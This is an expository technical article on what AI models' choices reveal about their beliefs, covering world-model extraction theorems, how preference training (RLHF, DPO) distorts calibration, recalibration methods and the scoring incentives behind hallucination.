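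For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't tell us which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations is that the agent gets reward for doing exactly what it does and is perfect at getting it. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the chess example, adds almost nothing to the program's length. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases and goals is more complex than these degenerate explanations. They conclude that inferring what an agent wants requires "normative assumptions" about its goals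 or its rationality, which we can't get from observation.

Researchers can also learn how behaviour relates to goals from examples where the goals are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, and it infers rewards well even from poor demonstrations. However, the behaviour it is later given must come from the same distribution as its training examples. To use this method on a language model's beliefs, developers would need many similar models whose goals and beliefs they already knew.

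### Knowing the reward, and limiting the possible values

These problems also apply to models, even though developers choose a model's reward. The reward determines which actions training reinforces, but the goals a model learns need not be the same as the reward. Suppose developers set the rewards in the earlier bet to $+1$ and $-2$, and the event happens 80% of the time. Two models, one with the first agent's belief and values and the other with the second's, would make the same choices and earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about humans, whose goals are not the same as the reproductive success that evolution selects for.

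The log loss used in pre-training gives some reason to expect the model to hold the accurate belief, but that reason doesn't come from the reward on actions.

A limit on how much values can differ between states also limits the possible beliefs. By the odds formula above, if a model values rewards at most twice as much in one state as in the other, its true odds are between half and double the odds its choices suggest. For choices that suggest a probability of 0.8, the possible beliefs are:

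| Largest allowed ratio of values between states | Possible beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 (same value in both states) | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| No limit | Anything between 0 and 1 |

If an agent's goals are completely fixed, its success across many tasks can also narrow down what it believes about its environment. But for an agent that maximizes expected utility, no set of ordinary choices can establish the limit on values. That requires other evidence, such as how developers trained the model or what researchers find inside it.

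## How far success across many tasks narrows the possible beliefs

The rule "treat if there is a fever" works as long as fever remains a good sign of illness. It fails if patients start taking a drug that suppresses fever, or if the illness becomes rarer. An agent that keeps choosing well through many such changes seems to need an accurate picture of its environment. Two theorems confirm this in a limited sense by showing that a researcher who knows the agent's goal could work out that picture from its choices alone.

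The theorems assume the goal is known, so they don't separate beliefs from values. If an agent had a false belief and values that exactly compensated for it, a researcher using them would recover the accurate probability instead of the one the agent holds.

### Success in changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision, such as whether to treat a patient. A *causal model* of the agent's environment shows which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. Researchers can change the environment by *intervening* on a variable, for example by fixing its value regardless of its usual causes, or by choosing at random between several interventions. The agent is told about the change but gets no further training, like a doctor who moves to a ward where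 every patient has already taken a certain drug. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible choice.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret after any such change, its choices determine the causal model of every variable that affects its utility, directly or indirectly, including variables it never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the utility function, that no single decision rule is best in every environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that matter for utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their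 environment.

To extract the model, a researcher looks for the point where the agent's choice flips. Take the earlier treatment decision, with its threshold of 0.2. The researcher wants to know the probability $p$ that patients are ill if everyone has been exposed to a virus. The agent treats them, which shows only that $p$ is above 0.2. The researcher then describes a lottery in which everyone is exposed with probability $q$, and otherwise everyone is kept healthy. The chance of illness is now $qp$, so the agent switches from waiting to treating when

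$$qp = 0.2.$$

If it switches at $q = 0.25$, then $p = 0.8$. If the same test with nobody exposed gives a switch at $q = 0.5$, the probability of illness without exposure is 0.4, so exposure doubles the risk. The researcher keeps the payoffs and the threshold fixed, and varies the probability until it crosses the threshold.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are those in which a variable affects outcomes but not average utility. For example, a variable might make the results of every action more spread out without making them better or worse on average. The agent could ignore this variable because it would never change the best choice.

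### Success at many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

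Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The theorem states that the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The extraction again depends on a switch between choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70% of the time. A researcher offers it a goal that it can reach either by pressing a left button and then opening the door at most $r$ times in ten tries, or by pressing a right button and then opening it more than $r$ times. As the researcher raises $r$, the best possible robot switches from right to left at $r = 7$, because the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. From that switch alone, the researcher can tell the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 tries and a switch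 at 70, the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%.

Less capable agents may switch too early or too late, but long goals limit the error. A goal with fifty tries has a depth of 101, because each try counts as two steps and the button as one. At that depth, an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent still reveals the 70% to within 9 percentage points.

One-step goals don't have this effect. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose perfectly among immediate outcomes while its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not its probability of success.

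The extraction was also tested on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell at about the rate the theorem gives. This is encouraging, although a 20-state environment is far simpler than what a language model usually deals with.

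### Perfect predictions in training, different choices afterwards

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model and picks the action that this model favours. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment, a condition called *grounding* that a reward on actions cannot guarantee.

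In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. In training, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%. The AI is then deployed to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two internal models that give identical predictions for training but different predictions for patients on the drug.

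| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Cured in training, both models | Cured with the drug, model 1 | Cured with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B only | A only |
| **Cure rate** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

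An AI with model 1 would choose treatment B for patients on the drug, and an AI with model 2 would choose treatment A. Both models fit everything the observer saw in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

The observer can still put bounds on how much better the AI expects B to be than A. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already have level 1. The patients of these types cured by B make up 40% of all patients, and those cured by A make up 20%, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and training included no data on how they respond at level 1. If A cures all of them and B none, B's total advantage is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. If B cures all of them and A none, it is $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, which makes A's advantage over B $-0.8$. Bellot and colleagues calculate these two worst cases, $-0.4$ for B and $-0.8$ for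 A. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other is better in every model that fits. B's advantage ranges from $-0.4$ to $0.8$, so either treatment could be better and the observer can't rule out either one.

The observer could make a prediction if more patients were already at level 1. If types 1 and 4 remained equally common but together made up more than two thirds of patients, B would do better in every model that fits.

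Weaker assumptions widen the range:

| What the observer assumes | Possible advantage of B over A |
|---|---|
| The AI's predictions in training are exactly right | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its predictions are off by at most 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Its own goal counts at least 90% of cures as successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 to 1 |

In the last case, Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour never rules out any decision, however much of it the observer has seen.

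### Which quantities the tasks identify

The medical example is consistent with the theorem about changed environments, because the theorem assumes success after every intervention, including the one that fixes blood pressure. If the AI had also trained on patients taking the drug, it would have seen how often each treatment cured them, and at most one of the two models would have matched those cure rates. Bellot and colleagues show more generally that training in several environments tightens the bounds.

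Success at more goals in the same environment may not narrow an agent's possible beliefs about cause and effect. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change together, such as blood pressure and recovery, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one affects the other. An agent could therefore be optimal for every goal in an unchanged hospital without knowing what would happen if a drug held everyone's blood pressure at a fixed level. Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

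Some beliefs remain undetermined even when an agent makes optimal choices on every test. In the table, B fails patients of type 3 in training, although A would have cured them. Suppose instead that B cures type 3 and fails type 2. Both treatments then have the same cure rates as before at each level of blood pressure, but B no longer fails anyone whom A would have cured. Each patient receives only one treatment, so an AI rewarded for cures makes the same choices in training whichever of these two accounts it believes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even an exact model of what each action leads to doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened to the same case under a different action. Whether a decision harmed someone often depends on what would have happened otherwise.

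### Recovering a model is not the same as reading or reporting it

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if its policy holds enough information to reconstruct one. Richens and colleagues say they don't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Like the earlier table of treatment choices, a long list of goals with the right first action for each would pass the door test even though the number 0.7 appears nowhere in it.

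For a neural network, the information must also be in the activations, because they produce the policy. But it could be spread over many activations in a form that no simple probe can read. A network may also represent its environment accurately but plan badly, in which case a probe could detect knowledge that its choices don't reveal.

Neither theorem shows that the agent would give the right number if asked. The 70% comes from the robot's button choices, and a robot that also answers questions could say "50%" without changing any of those choices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses Richens and Everitt's idea of an agent that acts optimally after any change to its environment, but still treats honest reporting as a separate problem.

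### How closely language models fit the conditions

Answering a question when the reward depends only on correctness is much like pursuing a one-step goal, because no later choice depends on how likely the answer was to be right.

Longer tasks come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer, and its best choice depends on how likely each plan is to work. A coding agent faces similar choices when it decides whether to rerun a failing test, try another fix or ask for help. If its training includes many such choices, with varied odds and stakes, the agent has to track those odds to do well.

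But language models usually sample their actions at random, see only part of their environment, and succeed at some tasks while failing at similar ones. Several papers from 2026 address these differences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to agents that randomize and to partly hidden environments, though the guarantee for randomizing agents is weaker. It also requires agents to succeed at far fewer goals.

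Nayebi replaces success at every goal with a more realistic condition, low average regret over a set of test goals. Under this condition, a test constrains the agent's choices more when its options differ more in how often they succeed. If one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent with a regret of 5% of the best success rate can choose wrongly in only about 6% of cases. If the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, it can choose wrongly every time and still have a regret below 5%. When the environment is partly hidden, different hidden processes can also make the same choices optimal on every test. The agent must remember the differences between past events that matter for the tests, but you can't necessarily tell from its choices what caused those differences.

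Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming uniform competence at all. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses actions based only on its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some long enough goal on which it fails more often. Real agents may also succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter for their tasks. For example, a web agent may need to know whether a login will work, but not what most of the other links on the page do.

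Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices give an accurate estimate of the transition's probability, however it performs on other goals. With 50 tries, a failure rate of 5% and a true probability of 0.7, the error is at most about 0.02. Confirming that the agent does well requires knowing the true probability, so the procedure can check a model's implicit estimate of, for example, a login's success rate only if someone has already measured that rate.

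## What preference training does to a model's probabilities

Pre-training fits a model's output probabilities to frequencies in text, and preference training then changes them. The reward favours some answers over others, while a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting probabilities. The optimum under both has an exact formula, which shows how a mild preference becomes near certainty.

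### The optimum of reward with a penalty

The penalty in RLHF grows as the model moves away from the *reference model*, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the reference model's probability for the answer $y$, let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability from the model in training (the *policy*), and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Training maximizes

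$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Since $r = \beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

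The denominators don't add up to 1, so call their total $Z$ and divide by it. The objective becomes $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, describe $\pi^*$ as a tilted version of the reference distribution. Training multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

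Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and is calibrated, so the first answer is right in 60% of such cases. The scorer has no access to the correct answer, so it rewards each answer with its estimated probability of being right, which is also 0.6 and 0.4. The odds of the first answer start at 1.5, and the tilt multiplies them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Final probability of the first answer |
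|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.99 |

The first answer is still right only 60% of the time. The model's probability before training and the scorer's estimate both matched that rate, so the overconfidence comes from using an estimate as a reward when the penalty for shifting the model's probabilities is small.

The example assumes that there are only two answers, that the scorer gives the higher reward to the answer the reference model already makes more probable, and that training reaches the optimum. If the scorer had rewarded both answers equally, the probabilities would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4. If it had rewarded the second answer by 0.2 more than the first, the first answer's probability would have fallen to 0.17 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always include an explicit penalty and rarely train to convergence.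 They still consider the formula a reasonable model, because a policy that starts at the reference model and stops early usually remains close to it.

### Belief and reward in one number

Taking logarithms of the odds between two answers separates the two influences:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

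The first term on the right is the model's estimate before preference training, and the second reflects the scorer's preference. Someone who sees only the trained policy can observe their sum but not the separate terms. At $\beta = 0.1$, a probability of about 0.92 could come from a reference probability of 0.6 with a reward difference of 0.2, 0.8 with a difference of 0.1, or 0.92 with no difference.

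Bets raised the same difficulty, since they reveal only the product of probability and value. But here a developer can recover the original probability by looking it up in the reference model, or by dividing out the tilt if they know the rewards and $\beta$. People who use a released model usually can't do either.

DPO aims at the same optimum. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that DPO does use a likelihood-based loss, but that the loss applies to preferences. The model predicts that a rater will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

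$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. Log loss then gives this prediction a target, which is how often raters prefer the first answer. How often the first answer is *right* doesn't enter into it.

Even when the model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, its probabilities for the answers can be extreme. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 0.5 each, raters prefer the first 60% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The prediction equals 0.6 when the policy's odds for the first answer are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy writes that answer 98% of the time. If the data contain only one rating of the pair, the loss keeps falling however large the odds for the preferred answer become.

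In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term *preference collapse* for a policy that favours an answer more strongly than people do. They argue that the effect spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the trained models put most of their probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

### Calibration before and after post-training

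OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. OpenAI took part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams used elsewhere in the report, so the probabilities got worse without a comparable loss of knowledge.

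Most later developers have not published this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. More recent evidence therefore comes mainly from models with public weights.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pre-trained and post-trained versions of six such models on MMLU. It calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options of each question.

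| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 before post-training and 0.19 after it with a plain prompt. It was 0.22 with the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the format is part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the post-trained models the same answer either as their own or as the user's, and asked whether it was true. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the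 answer appeared as the model's own.

These models went through several kinds of post-training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the damage came from preference training. A comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues better isolates its effect and tests their theory that log loss calibrates whole answers.

### Calibration over meanings, and where the theory stops

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, whatever its wording. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same thing. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words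 or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

In their theory, a model is calibrated when multiplying the probabilities of all the wordings of its favoured answer by any common factor, and then rescaling, would not lower the log loss. Each such adjustment is an exponential tilt like the one in the formula above.

Preference training also tilts the model's probabilities, but the tilt depends on reward. In the example with two answers, moving from 0.6 to 0.92 raises the expected log loss from 0.67 to 1.05. Pre-training would reverse that move. In preference training, only the penalty for leaving the reference model opposes it, and the optimum of 0.92 already accounts for that penalty.

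The theory also covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses under log loss. It doesn't extend to RLHF or DPO, though a model trained that way could still be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the requirement that a model can predict the distribution of its own answers. They added small trainable components to five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and trained these components to make that prediction from the question alone. Models with more accurate predictions were better calibrated.

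Step-by-step reasoning breaks the requirement, because the model usually can't predict what answer its reasoning will reach. Pre-trained models that reasoned through grade-school math problems were *underconfident*. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one. So poor calibration isn't always a sign of preference training.

The researchers tested preference training more directly by comparing three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The supervised model had also learned to follow instructions, so instruction-following alone can't explain the difference. The result comes from only one lineage, but it is what we would expect if log loss maintains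 calibration and a loss on preferences does not.

### Rewards for confident wording

Preference training also rewards tone, because raters and reward models judge the whole response. According to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that express more confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then makes confident responses more likely. The paper proposes calibrating the reward model or adjusting how training calculates the reward.

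The tilt formula shows how this differs from sharpening the odds between answers. Suppose confident wording earns a bonus $b$ whatever the answer. The odds of confident wording against hedged wording then rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$ on every question, including those where the model is probably wrong. If the model hedges equally often whichever answer it gives, the odds between the answers don't change, so only its wording becomes overconfident.

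*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives an idea of how large the bonus can be. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. If a developer used these scores directly with $\beta = 1$, the gap between the last two scores would multiply the odds of expressing certainty rather than hedging by about 15. A model that had hedged half the time and expressed certainty the other half would then hedge about 6% of the time.

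People in the same study relied on plain statements 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones 10%. This reward model also gave hedged statements low scores, but unlike people, it scored plain statements much higher than emphatic ones.

### Whether one temperature can undo the change

*Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's log-odds by one number $T$. Values above 1 pull the probabilities closer together without changing which answer is most likely. If preference training had only multiplied every log-odds by the same factor, setting $T$ to that factor would restore the original probabilities exactly.

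The example with two answers comes close to this case. At $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the log-odds of the first answer from 0.41 to 2.41, and a temperature of 5.9 returns its probability from 0.92 to 0.6. If the reference model and the scorer both give the first answer to another question 0.9, training raises its probability above 0.9999, and the same temperature lowers it to 0.85, slightly below the original. If the scorer had made the less likely answer the more likely one, no temperature could have restored the original order.

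*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment on an RLHF model that seemed very miscalibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem. On a question with two answers, that temperature lowers a probability of 90% to 71% and one of 99% to 86%. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

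Temperature scaling still works well on many models in 2026. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fitted one temperature on questions with known answers. This lowered the ECE on MMLU from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. In tests of language models as content moderators, *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that one temperature per model cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. Each model needed its own temperature, and the best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

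Luo and colleagues also looked for where in the network post-training has its effect. They read off a provisional answer at every layer of the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When both versions gave the same final answer, their layers differed little and the post-trained model was only more confident, which looks like rescaling. On questions where the final answers differed, the two versions diverged sharply at some middle layer, which is a change in the computation.

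They then fitted a temperature without using any correct answers, taking the pre-trained model as a guide to how confident the post-trained one should be. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE to 2.9%. The pre-trained model therefore still supplied most of the information needed to recalibrate the post-trained one.

A single temperature is sometimes not enough to correct a model's calibration after RLHF, because the size of the error can vary from case to case. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore predict a separate temperature for every token in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They report calibration improvements of 10 to 50% over earlier methods.

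*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports another kind of failure. On a task about humour, rescaling GPT-5-mini's stated confidence with a single temperature lowered its ECE from 0.329 to 0.136. *Platt scaling*, which can also add a constant to the log-odds, lowered it to 0.031. The constant matters because no temperature can turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%. But even after Platt scaling, the Brier score was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The confidences now closely matched how often answers were correct, but they did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

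In an extreme case, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a best temperature of 47.9 for a model trained on correctness. Applying that temperature squeezed all the model's confidences into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 but left their order unchanged.

### Whether the ranking survives

AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Raising every confidence without changing their order doesn't affect AUROC, and neither does applying a temperature to yes-or-no judgments.

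Xie, Liu and Yao trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct in different ways on the same data from seven tasks. The averages for supervised fine-tuning and DPO were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered the ECE, but Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to higher accuracy, which moved closer to the model's confidence, though that confidence was still too high. The fall in AUROC is more worrying because the ranking became worse. But almost all of the fall came from grade-school mathematics, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Gains and losses on the other six tasks nearly cancelled out. These results are only indirect evidence about training on human preferences, because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement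 learning and the training data came from benchmark tasks with known answers.

The same experiment shows why the spread of the probabilities matters in practice. The models looked up documents for a trivia question whenever their confidence was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the original model looked something up rose from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence values were near 0 or 1. Over the same range, the share for the model with supervised fine-tuning rose from 2% to 84%. An operator could therefore adjust how often the fine-tuned model searched to suit the cost of a search, but had little control over the original model.

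### Repair by further training

Xiao and colleagues propose *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, which trains a model further after RLHF or DPO. In the basic form, the model learns the correct options for 3,000 multiple-choice questions under log loss, which gives its probabilities for those options a proper target again. The researchers compared this with a single temperature on four models, using new questions from the three training datasets and science questions from a dataset not used in training. The table gives the ECE of the chosen option.

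| Model | Same datasets: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning | Other dataset: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on the familiar datasets. On the other dataset, temperature scaling still worked for Llama and Vicuna but did little for OLMo and Mistral, which suggests that one rescaling could not correct those two models' errors on every dataset. But when ECE covered all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning for every model on the familiar datasets.

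The fine-tuned models kept most of the gains from preference training. With GPT-4 as the judge, they won 46% to 62% of direct comparisons with the original models. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose slightly. But because the method uses correct answers, it may teach the models new estimates instead of uncovering the ones they had before preference training. The calibration tests were all multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the repair extends to free-text answers.

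Pushing accuracy further made calibration harder to maintain. Xiao and colleagues argue that there is a highest accuracy at which a given kind of model can still be perfectly calibrated, and that models are usually below it just after preference training. A second version of their method also trains on the text of the questions and adds a term that penalizes miscalibration. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but left an ECE of 0.09. Accuracy reached 90% without the penalty, but calibration was poor. Training with only the penalty brought the ECE almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the same as random guessing among four options.

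## What rewarding only correct answers does to confidence

A correctness-only reward ignores tone, but it still encourages a model to answer confidently rather than admit ignorance. Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, giving that answer scores $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero, so we can infer almost nothing about how sure a model was from the fact that it answered.

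*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why language models still produce *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements. The problem starts in pre-training. If a person's birthday appears at most once in the training text, no pattern in other birthdays will help the model infer it. A calibrated model could spread its probability over all 365 dates, but any date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pre-trained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading does not reward it for doing so.

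Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". This scoring affects training even when the benchmarks aren't part of it, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

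### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold $t$, stating it in the question, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points and the average score is $4p - 3$. A model that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

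A model that follows this rule reveals only whether the probability it assigns to its best answer is above or below 75%. We can't tell whether that probability is 76% or 99%, or what probabilities it assigns to the other answers. The inference also assumes that the model gives errors the full weight of the stated penalty. If it gave them only half that weight, it would act as if the penalty were 1.5 and answer whenever $p$ was above 0.6.

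Asking the same question with many different thresholds narrows the range, as varying the stakes did for the treatment decision. Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioral calibration* for answering when, and only when, the threshold is below one's probability of being right. Researchers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. Accuracy above the threshold isn't enough to establish it, though. Suppose a model is certain to be right on 80 questions and has a 50% chance on another 20. If it answers them all, it gets about 90% right, well above a threshold of 75%. But it should have declined the 20 uncertain questions, because it loses a point on average for each one it answers.

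In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

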